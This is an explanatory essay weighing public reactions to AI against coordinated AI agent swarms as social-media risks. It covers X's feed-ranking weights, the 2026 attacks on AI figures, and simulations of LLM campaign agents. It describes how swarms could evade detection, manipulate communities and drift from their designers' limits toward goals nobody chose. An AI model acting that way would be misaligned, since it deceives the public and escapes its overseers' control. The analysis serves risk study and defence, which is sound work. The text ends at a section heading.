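# Human reactions on social media and coordinated AI agents compared as sources of AI risk

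## The two risks and the feeds that connect them

Social media platforms carry both news about artificial intelligence (AI) and posts that AI systems write. If AI causes serious harm through these platforms, the harm could come mainly from how people react to AI or from what groups of AI agents do there. There is a case for ranking either risk first. A third view is that both risks depend on the software that decides what people see.

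In this comparison, a human reaction is anything people believe, say or do in response to AI or news about it, including panic, hype, attachment to a chatbot, protest and violence. Suppose someone falsely posts that an AI system has seized control of a hospital's drug pumps. The post reaches a million people in an afternoon, and frightened families pull patients out of the wards, even though no AI system has done anything.

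An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that takes actions, such as posting or writing code, without a human prompt for each step. The worry here is that many agents could act together. For example, they might run two thousand accounts, each with its own name and habits, and spend a year in local groups spreading doubt about whether the county counts votes honestly.

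Both harms depend on what people believe, since the vote-counting campaign fails if it convinces nobody. In the hospital case people are reacting to AI, while in the election case AI agents carry out the campaign. Some cases will involve both, because agents could also spread the hospital rumor.

### What counts as a swarm

An agent swarm is a large group of AI agents with lasting identities that coordinate toward shared goals and adapt to what happens. The most cited features come from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*. They define a malicious swarm by five properties:

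1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

Older campaigns relied on what platforms call coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. In its classic form, operators repeat a message on a manual schedule until the volume of posts and likes makes an algorithm show it more widely. Detectors catch such accounts by their similar behavior. A swarm of AI agents could give every account its own slang and posting rhythm, which would make the similarity much harder to find. It could also produce a more convincing synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many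 independent people agree.

Human-run influence operations have a poor record. Schroeder and colleagues report that during the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove. This is a reason to expect AI swarms to be more effective, but it doesn't show that they are.

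The word "bot" is too broad for this comparison. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a post and publishes it under their own name is using a writing tool, which need not involve any of the five properties. Five hundred automated accounts run from a script may have lasting identities, a shared goal and a presence on several platforms, but they keep doing the same thing until their owner rewrites the script. Autonomous agents plan, read the responses they get and change their approach without anyone approving each step.

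Proof that a language model wrote a post doesn't show how much an agent decided, because a human may have chosen the goal. According to Schroeder and colleagues, one adversary could run thousands of AI personas. It is also hard to tell how much agents decide on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

According to the article, the harms it describes are most likely where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation practices favor coordinated messages of doubtful origin. The hospital rumor also needs a way to spread, which on most large platforms is a ranked feed.

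### How a feed ranks posts

A recommendation algorithm chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Most large platforms disclose little about theirs. X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 and updated it on 15 May. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) found that the January release left out the trained model and the numbers that set how much each user action counts.

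The description that X (2026) attached to the May version sets out the process, which runs when a user opens the feed:

1. **Gather candidates.** The system looks up the user's recent engagement (recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares and watch time) and the accounts the user follows. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from those accounts. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from everyone else. It converts the user and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
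2. **Filter.** The system drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. **Predict.** Phoenix also contains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which X adapted from the Grok-1 model. For each remaining post it estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions. They include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, and also blocking, muting and reporting.
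4. **Add up.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and sums the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

5. **Sort.** After some adjustments, the system puts the posts in order of score and keeps the top ones. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

Actions that suggest interest have positive weights, and actions that suggest annoyance have negative ones. The score is a proxy metric, a stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, such as showing users posts they are glad to have seen.

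Suppose the formula gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −20 (these weights are invented). For a calm post about AI, the model predicts a like with probability 0.05, a reply with 0.002 and a block with 0.0005, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.06. For an alarming post, a like is less likely (0.04), but a reply (0.015) and a block (0.002) are more likely, so the post scores 0.04 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.15. The alarming post ranks above the calm one, although users are less likely to like it and four times as likely to block its author.

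Real weights are now available too. On 13 August 2026 X released a much larger body of code, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed the values for the Russian security site SecurityLab. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing by copied link 20. On the negative side, a block has −31.2, a mute −58.8 and a report −234. The same two posts come out like this:

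| | Calm post | Alarming post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Probability of a block | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Score with the invented weights (1, 10, −20) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Score with X's August weights (0.5, 5, −31.2) | 0.019 | 0.033 |

The alarming post still scores higher, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.5, and a small change could erase its lead. With X's weights, the two posts would tie if the predicted chance of a block rose from 0.2% to a little over 0.24%. With the invented weights, it would have to reach 0.65%. The probabilities are invented in both cases, and the example uses only three actions, while the August code predicts about sixty by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the repository. The example shows how a feed could favor alarm with no term for alarm in its formula, and that the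 result depends on how often alarming posts irritate people as well as provoke them. It cannot show whether X's feed does favor alarm, which would take experiments on feeds.

Amplification by the feed is the extra exposure a post gets because the algorithm ranks it higher than it would appear in a neutral ordering such as newest first. The scoring formula has no term for whether the author is a person, so a frightened human and an agent posting the same words to the same audience could get much the same score, if the agent's account gets past the spam and safety filters.

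### Predictions, not counts

Each weight in the formula multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, and the number of likes or reports a post has already received is not part of the sum. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which spread after the August release, is therefore wrong. X added a note to the code the next day to explain this, as Antipov recounts. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score.

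A thousand likes bought from fake accounts add nothing to the sum directly and help only if they change what the model predicts or which posts become candidates. Mass reporting is similarly limited because, according to Antipov, a negative action counts for ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. A crowd that opens a post from a link in a group chat should therefore have much less effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or the model's training.

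The adjustments after the sum can also change the order. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. A second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. If the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts can rise from 5 to 20. If the calm post in the example comes from such an author and the alarming one from an account the user does not follow, the calm post scores 0.049 and the alarming one 0.024, which reverses their order although the content of both posts is the same.

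Outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run exactly the code X published. The published weights are a snapshot, and platforms change such numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* noted about an earlier release of Twitter's code. X's formula may also differ in detail from TikTok's or YouTube's.

### Reach, steering and control

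Someone who wants to use a recommendation algorithm, whether a person or an agent, can have three degrees of influence over it.

Reach means getting one's own posts shown, and anyone who writes a post that draws replies has some. X's code also includes a way to lift a post with under 1,000 views, by an author with under 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. The penalty for repeated posts applies to each author separately, so an operator with a hundred accounts could avoid it by posting once from each. A later step in X's ranking spaces out similar posts, which would hurt copied posts more than posts from agents that vary their wording.

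Steering means changing what the algorithm learns. X's transformer learned from records of what users did, and it predicts from each user's recent behavior. Accounts that like, reply and linger on posts in a chosen pattern add to those records. If they add enough, they could shift the model's predictions for real users who behave similarly, even about posts the accounts' operator never wrote. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, argues that political preferences once visible in X's code are now in the trained model, which learned that posts with many likes and replies are likely to interest others. If that is right, nobody can tell from the code alone whether someone has steered the model.

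Control means setting the algorithm's code or goals. At X, the company has this control and uses it regularly. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that X began to favor such replies in July 2026. In October its owner, Elon Musk, described new models meant to predict better how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X had not explained how much weight these predictions would carry relative to likes and replies. Outsiders can propose changes, but X decides whether to adopt them. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduced remarks to TechCrunch in which X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said engineers would consider code submitted by the public.

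The worked example illustrates how much more influence a swarm would gain from controlling the feed than from reach alone. Cutting X's reply weight from 5 to 1, with both posts and all the predicted probabilities unchanged, gives the calm post a score of 0.011 and the alarming one −0.027. That edit would apply to every post in every user's feed, whereas a swarm with only reach would have to win attention post by post.

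### How to compare the two risks

It is unclear whether any published study measures both risks on one scale. Schroeder and colleagues discuss only swarms and don't estimate the probability of the harms they describe, so their article can't settle whether a swarm is more dangerous than a panic. The two risks have to be compared on separate measures, and four useful ones are likelihood, severity, speed and reversibility.

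Likelihood is the chance that serious harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how many people it hurts and how badly. Multiplying them gives expected harm, which is a reasonable start but leaves out a lot. A 10% chance of an event that injures 100 people and a 1% chance of one that injures 1,000 both come to ten expected injuries, but few governments would prepare for them in the same way.

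Speed is the time from the first post to the harm, compared with the time platforms and authorities need to notice and respond. A hospital rumor could cause harm within hours. Swarms might take months and still cause harm before platforms and authorities can respond. In the harassment campaigns that Schroeder and colleagues envisage, the targets may have left public life before monitoring teams can tell the agents from genuine critics.

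Reversibility is how far the damage can be undone. A correction can end a rumor, but it can't revive a patient who died after leaving the ward. Swarms could also do lasting damage that is less visible. If agents fill the web with fabricated stories and AI companies train new models on them, the falsehoods can persist in the models after the original posts are gone. Which harm seems worse can depend on the criterion. A panic that ends within a weekend may seem worse than a slow loss of trust in election offices if speed matters most, but milder if reversibility does.

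## The case that human reactions are the greater risk

In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the house of a politician who had backed a data center. Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the home of an AI company's chief executive. Neither attack needed any advance in AI. The main reason to rank human reactions above agent swarms is that people are already doing harm, while the worst harms that Schroeder and colleagues expect from swarms are still forecasts.

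The case also rests on what people can do. An agent on social media can post, reply and click, but the billions of people who use these platforms can also vote, sell shares, sign laws, burn power cables or kill someone. An operator who wants to cause any of those actions through a feed has to get the agents to persuade a person. On this view, serious harm from a feed always requires a human reaction, whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

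That last step would also lead to the odd conclusion that fraud victims are a greater risk than fraudsters, since every fraud depends on the victim's decision to pay. If agents trick a crowd into attacking a power station, the attack would not have happened without the agents. Ranking human reactions first requires cases in which people do harm without agents pushing them.

### Threats and attacks

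The best-documented case is the attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors say that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It burned the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

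Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). The alleged victims are Altman and a security guard (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

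His public defender attributes the attack to an acute mental health crisis, and the judge granted her request for an evaluation. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, says she has seen no evidence of mental illness and that he understood his mission. If the defense is right, the attack is weaker evidence of public anger over AI, although a person in crisis can still choose a target based on what he reads.

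Gunfire hit Altman's house again within days, Barr reported. The same month, on 6 April, shots struck the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, and the gunman left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt.

Staff at AI companies have faced threats too. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees in San Francisco were told to shelter in place in November 2025 after a man threatened to attack people at the company's offices. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* (July 2026) reports that on 15 April a man slipped in behind an employee to the lobby of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that somebody was going to kill the executive and that he had come to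 give a warning. It isn't clear from this account whether he was making a threat or passing one on, and the encounter ended without violence.

Attacks on infrastructure have done more damage than attacks on people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, compiled a timeline of recent incidents. The table combines cases from his *War Against Technology* (2026), including the April attacks on Gibson's and Altman's houses, with a mosque attack described in Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters*.

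| Target | Grievance | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla factory near Berlin, 2024 | Technology and Elon Musk | Production stopped for several days; Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros |
| AI data center site in Meudon, France, November 2025 | Surveillance and AI weapons | Arson at a construction site |
| Berlin power cables, early 2026 | Fossil fuels and the power used by AI data centers | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power |
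| Ron Gibson's house, April 2026 | Data centers | 13 shots, no injuries |
| Sam Altman's house, April 2026 | Fear that AI will cause human extinction | A burned gate, no injuries |
| Islamic Center of San Diego, May 2026 | Neo-Nazism, incel culture, nihilism and fear of technology | Three people killed |

The deadliest case has the weakest link to AI. Abrams finds a strong fear of technology in the manifesto left by the two teenagers who attacked the San Diego mosque, but neo-Nazism explains their choice of target much better. The Berlin case is also mixed. AI gave Vulkangruppe, the anarchist network that claimed responsibility, a new motive, but the group has been attacking technology infrastructure since 2011, long before ChatGPT.

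Lubrano sees no coordinated international campaign in this record, only lone actors and small cells converging on similar targets. Nobody keeps a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so a count of them over time would be unreliable. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* similarly cautions that the two incidents involving Altman and Gibson do not establish a unified movement.

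Another attempt to connect the violence to social media is Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written in November for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). She separates people whose whole aim is to destroy a technology, or industrial society itself, from other extremists who borrow anti-technology ideas. She argues from "exemplar cases" that anti-technology posts may lead people in either group to violence. Chosen cases can show that this is possible, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people see such posts and do nothing.

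### Money and hype

Reactions to AI also affect investment. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) quoted a client note in which the investment bank Jefferies said that opposition to data centers and some canceled projects were "sapping confidence" among investors. This is thin evidence of financial harm, because the note describes investors' mood and can't separate the effect of angry posts from that of a project losing its permit.

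Enthusiasm about AI can mislead people as much as anger can. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, on two extremes: people who expect everyone to end up painting watercolors at the beach, and "doomers" with a very dark view of humanity. The same article cited a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 chief executives and other managers. About two-thirds reported using AI, but the vast majority had seen little impact on their operations.

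That fits the claim that people react to AI before it has done anything. They may still be right, because a forecast of job losses can be sound even if few jobs have been lost so far.

### How reactions could become catastrophic

Incidents like the burned gate are far from catastrophic, so ranking human reactions first on severity as well as likelihood requires an explanation of how such incidents could lead to much greater harm. Four explanations seem plausible, though there is little direct evidence for any of them.

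One risk is bad policy made in haste. After a frightening event, officials are under pressure to act within days, and the quickest measure may target the wrong people. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) reports that US law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centers as a potential national security threat. She argues that wider surveillance would confirm what the angriest opponents already believe. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, reaches the same conclusion. People have historically turned to violence when they felt a tangible harm and saw the legitimate ways of objecting close, and a government that treats objectors as suspects closes one of those ways.

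False alarms could do damage more slowly, by teaching people to ignore warnings. Suppose a city hears of five AI emergencies in a year and one of them is real. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right four times out of five. If viral rumors add another 15 false alarms, that person will be right 19 times out of 20, but the real emergency will be just as dangerous as before. The panic over Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, may have had some of this effect. People can learn to trust some sources more than others, so the effect would be weaker for warnings from a body with a good record.

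Hype could also push companies and governments to race. An executive who sees an impressive demonstration go viral and believes that a rival is months ahead will be more tempted to cut safety testing short. The rival sees the rushed release and does the same, and the two companies may never learn that the demonstration was misleading. Fortune quoted a complaint about rivalry between the labs from Roon, a pseudonymous account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher. Roon's post said they were squandering public trust in AI to win minor points against each other.

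It is unclear how much social media contributes to the racing. The prospect of enormous profits would drive companies to compete even without it. Governments also have their own motives. Abrams notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed at supremacy over China. Hype probably speeds up a race somewhat, but that doesn't mean it starts one.

The last route is conflict that ends cooperation on safety, and at least its first step is visible. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence after the attack on Altman's house. Companies that see critics as a physical danger have a reason to stop sharing information with them, and the accused critics have less reason to help the companies. Outside researchers would then find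 fewer flaws before release.

Fear of a company's own staff could have a similar effect. *Beyond Misuse* lists the disenchanted AI researcher, acting out of moral injury, as a possible attacker whom counterterrorism agencies do not watch for. If companies responded by letting fewer employees see how a model behaves, they would shut out some of the people best placed to notice problems. This is still speculative. The accusations after April are on record, but there is no record of them causing a breakdown in safety work.

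### Did social media cause the attacks?

Several suspects did use social media. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to The Week's *AI*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Lubrano writes that Italian police arrested a man in Rome in April on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts, and that he ran an Instagram account, Nature_Pilled, with more than 200,000 followers. The account allegedly included instructions for 3D-printed weapons and explosives.

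Strangers also cheered the Altman attack. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes one comment saying it "should be a nightly occurrence". Praise after the attack can't have caused it, but could encourage the next attacker. Lubrano thinks the risk of copycats is real, since Moreno-Gama himself reportedly took inspiration from Mangione.

All this shows that suspects posted and that some people approved. To show that social media caused an attack, investigators would need to know what the attacker saw, whether it changed his mind and whether he would have found the same ideas elsewhere. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 without social media. In a podcast interview months beforehand, Moreno-Gama discussed attacking executives, so social media was not his only outlet.

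The survey evidence is only suggestive. Gallup and the Kettering Foundation surveyed more than 20,000 US adults in July and August 2025 and found that heavy social media users were more likely than others to say violence for a political goal is sometimes acceptable. Age was the strongest predictor, and adults under 30 were the most accepting. Young adults also tend to use social media a lot, so age may explain part of the link. People who already accept violence may also seek out angrier content online.

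The GNET article cites more relevant evidence, a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. But the study measured support for violence, not violent acts, and people can misunderstand survey questions about it. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence*, from Ohio State University, used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had meant by their answers. Many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action, or removing a president. Surveys that don't ask this follow-up question can therefore overstate support for violence.

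There is also evidence against this case. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, a summary of surveys that began in 2022, announces a preprint that found that support for political violence in the United States fell in mid-2026. The fall came after the April attacks and years of worsening opinion of AI. If hostility to AI were making Americans in general more violent, one would expect support to have risen.

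Surveys could still miss the few people who become violent. If one in 100,000 followers of a violent account went on to attack somebody, an account with 200,000 followers would produce two attackers. A survey of 20,000 of them would have about an 81% chance of including neither attacker. A feed could have a deadly effect that opinion polls would miss, so falling public support is only mildly reassuring.

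The scare over 5G phone networks offers a better parallel than the polls. Wischerath's *Emotions and Violence Legitimation in Conspiracy Narratives* links conspiracy stories about 5G mainly to arson and the harassment of key workers. Anyone could find and set fire to the objects those stories blamed, and the same is true of data centers. *Beyond Misuse* suggests why AI might make this worse. When an algorithm denies a claim for benefits, no single person made the decision, which the article calls an "accountability gap". People who can't find the person responsible may turn on a visible target, such as a famous chief executive or a building site. The article does not test this theory on data.

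Some of the anger comes from outside social media feeds. Leaders of AI companies have warned of mass job losses and worse. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can leave people desperate. A man who reads on social media that a machine will take his job and that nothing can stop it might be just as frightened if he read it in a newspaper. Whether ranked feeds amplify hostility is a separate question.

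Social media probably helped some of these people find ideas, examples or an audience, but the evidence is too weak to say that any of the attacks would not have happened without it.

### Opposition that lowers the risk

Most opposition to AI is nonviolent. In April 2026, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every council incumbent who was up for election after the council had approved a data center, according to Fortune (2026). Whether or not the voters chose well, they were taking part in ordinary democratic politics, as are residents who pack a zoning meeting because they fear higher electricity bills. Counting every protest as AI-related harm would make human reactions look far more dangerous than they are.

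The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern, not extremism. According to his lawyer, Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. Any judgment of whether the peaceful campaign is to blame for his alleged crime should also count the many supporters who never attacked anyone.

Public alarm can also make AI safer. Politicians rarely regulate a powerful industry unless voters want them to, and worried voters give them a reason to require testing or fund inspectors. In June 2026, Abrams counted 14 states that were considering moratoriums on data centers while they studied the local effects. She also points to a recent executive order on AI and a bipartisan House bill as signs that government can respond constructively to public anger.

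These measures would affect the risk from AI to different degrees. A data center moratorium aimed at water use and power bills might slow the growth of computing power and give safety researchers more time, or it might just move the data center to another state. Rules on testing would address dangerous models more directly. In both cases, the alarm that worries investors could reduce the risk from AI, so the industry's financial losses can't simply be counted as a harm.

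Being heard may also reduce the violence. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in *Political Psychology* finding that intense anger tends to raise support for undemocratic practices only among people who think politicians ignore them. If that holds for AI, a moratorium or a serious public hearing could weaken the link between anger and violence even if people remain just as angry. Part of the danger in human reactions would then depend on how governments treat the people who object.

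### Could the harm reach the scale claimed for agents?

The direct harm so far is small. None of the attacks in the table motivated mainly by a grievance about AI killed anyone. Much of the infrastructure sabotage comes from left-wing and anarchist terrorism, which Lubrano notes made up 36% of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, by Europol's count. These attacks mostly hit property and seldom cause casualties, and he considers them far less severe than jihadist and right-wing terrorism.

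Harm from sabotage could grow more than harm from other human reactions. An arson attack during the Cannes Film Festival in 2025 cut power to about 160,000 homes, and sabotage of French railways during the Paris Olympics disrupted travel for about 800,000 passengers. AI was at most one motive among several in both cases, but they show how much disruption a small group can cause without AI agents. A long blackout in winter could kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. But power companies can repair cables, and a few arsonists can't easily keep a country without power for months.

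Killing on a much larger scale would probably need an army, a government or a company with a dangerous system to act on the reaction. Human panic and hatred have caused harm on that scale before. Bank runs have deepened depressions, and rumors have set off massacres. These precedents give little idea of how likely people are to do such harm because of AI, and nothing recorded since November 2025 comes close to that scale.

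The harms claimed for swarms have not been recorded at that scale either. Ranking swarms higher because their imagined worst case is larger is unfair without also imagining the worst case for human reactions, such as a government starting a war because it wrongly believes a rival has built a decisive AI weapon. The attacks put human reactions ahead for now if only recorded harm counts. A ranking by worst case depends on whether a swarm or a frightened public is more likely to push a government into a disastrous decision, and the attacks of 2026 are poor evidence about that.

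## The case that coordinated AI agents are the greater risk

People who consider coordinated AI agents the greater risk can accept that they have done little recorded harm so far. They argue that human reactions have limits that agents may lack. An influence campaign run by people can grow only as fast as its payroll, and a panic tends to fade as people tire of it or learn the facts. AI agents don't tire, and an operator can copy them cheaply. The agents may also coordinate faster than anyone can respond and come to pursue goals that no person chose.

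Suppose each of the two thousand accounts in the vote-counting campaign writes five posts or replies a day, and each one takes a person three minutes. That comes to 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. One operator using AI agents might be able to produce the same output.

### What a swarm could do

Schroeder and colleagues name five advances that they think make swarms more dangerous than older botnets, one of which is looser coordination. A central program can send thousands of personas the current story and a schedule, and each agent then adapts the story to its own conversations and reports back at intervals. If the agents interact enough, they may develop their own norms and division of labor. On this account, those norms could shift abruptly once enough agents adopt a new one, and the agents could then abandon limits their designers had set and end up with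 goals their operator didn't choose.

Agents can also map a social network, find its communities and write different messages for each. In the vote-counting campaign, one agent might ask a veterans' group about late military ballots while another asks a parents' group why the polling place at the school closed. Each question would raise doubts and seem to come from a member of the group.

Better mimicry makes the accounts harder to detect and their agreement more convincing. If twelve neighbors independently report seeing an unattended ballot box, that is good evidence. When one operator runs all twelve accounts, their posts are no better evidence than a single report from that operator, but a reader who takes them for twelve people will count them as twelve witnesses.

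Swarms could also improve their messages by experiment. An agent could post two versions of a claim, drop the one that gets fewer replies, and test a variation of the other. Schroeder and colleagues think that with enough data, swarms may run millions of these tests and spread the most successful versions at machine speed.

An estimate of millions of tests looks optimistic, because each test needs an audience. Suppose 2% of viewers reply to one version of a post and 2.5% reply to the other. A standard test needs about 13,800 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a million such tests would take more than 27 billion views. Detecting a version that doubles the reply rate from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,100 views of each, so a swarm could find big improvements much faster than small ones. These tests would also measure replies rather than persuasion, and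 a post can draw thousands of angry replies without changing anyone's vote.

The last advance is that AI agents could stay in a community for years, whereas human operations often wind down after the election they targeted. Agents could, for example, give good advice in a gardening group for two years and mention the county election office only in the month before an election. Schroeder and colleagues expect this kind of presence to gradually change a community's language and identity as well as its opinions.

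The case that AI swarms are the greater risk depends more on targeting than on volume. Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter mostly reached a small group of users, and posting ten times as much to the same people would have done little to reach anyone else.

### Ten agents with a hashtag

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would organize a campaign without human direction. The researchers simulated a network like X with 50 accounts, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 agents played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed.

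The researchers compared three settings and ran each three times, for 50 rounds. In the simplest setting, the campaign agents had a goal but no information about who else shared it. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the most organized setting, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a list of the top five for all the campaign agents to follow.

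| | Goal only | Goal and list of teammates | Joint strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts carrying the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

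Agents given just a list of names promoted one another about as much as agents that held strategy sessions. The list also produced about 60% of the gain in re-shares by ordinary users. A swarm might therefore have no command channel that defenders could find and shut down.

The campaign was not well disguised, though. On a measure of similarity between posts, the campaign agents scored 0.89 to 0.91 and the ordinary users about 0.62. Both groups ran on the same model, so the shared goal probably made the campaign posts alike. Detectors look for this kind of similarity. An operator could tell the agents to vary their wording, but the experiment doesn't show that they would then stay coordinated.

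### Changing simulated opinions

Changing a belief is harder than spreading a hashtag. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among 200 users, each a language model with a profile based on a real Reddit user's history. They added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority, and compared the users' positions after 50 rounds with those in a run without the agents.

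| Topic | Position the 80 agents argued | Users holding it without the agents | Users holding it with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favor | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues highlight effects of 12.5 to 33.2 percentage points, but that range excludes feminism, where the agents converted almost nobody. They explain the difference by the strength of the consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. But in the runs without AI agents, support ended higher for capitalism (89.4%) than for feminism (79.5%), so the explanation fits these results poorly.

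On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40, or one for every five users, did. At that ratio, a swarm would need 100 agents for a local group of 500 people and 200,000 for a city of a million users, so small communities look like much easier targets.

However, the number of users who see the agents' posts may matter more than the number of agents. In a separate test with a single agent among 50 users, the share of users opposed rose from 10.4% when nobody saw the agent's posts to 42.9% when everybody did. This is odd, because 20 agents among 200 users had no effect. If both results hold, a swarm's power depends heavily on how widely the feed shows its posts.

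*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation. Schroeder and two other members of the team also wrote the *Science* article on swarms, so the paper isn't an independent check of it. A run with 100,000 simulated civilians and 10,000 campaign agents showed only that the software works at that size.

The evidence on beliefs comes from smaller runs with 10,000 civilians. The researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two campaigns, one with 1,000 campaign agents and one without, and measured how much further beliefs moved toward the campaign's goal when the agents were present. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average extra movement was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions.

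These movements are small, and they depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Whenever the system measures a civilian's exposure to a post, it changes the civilian's belief score by

$$\Delta = p \times \tau \times u \times r \times \lambda \times d \times \gamma$$

*p* is a language model's rating of how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in the source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, *r* is a discount for seeing the same post again, λ is a rate set for the topic, *d* is the direction the post argues, and γ is the model's confidence.

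With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust, 0.1 for the topic's rate and 0.8 for confidence, and both weights at 1, each post moves the score by 0.016. Twenty different posts move it by 0.32, which is close to the largest effect in the study. If the researchers had set the topic's rate at 0.2, the same posts would have moved it by 0.64. The rule also has no separate term for people who react against a message.

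### What simulated users can show

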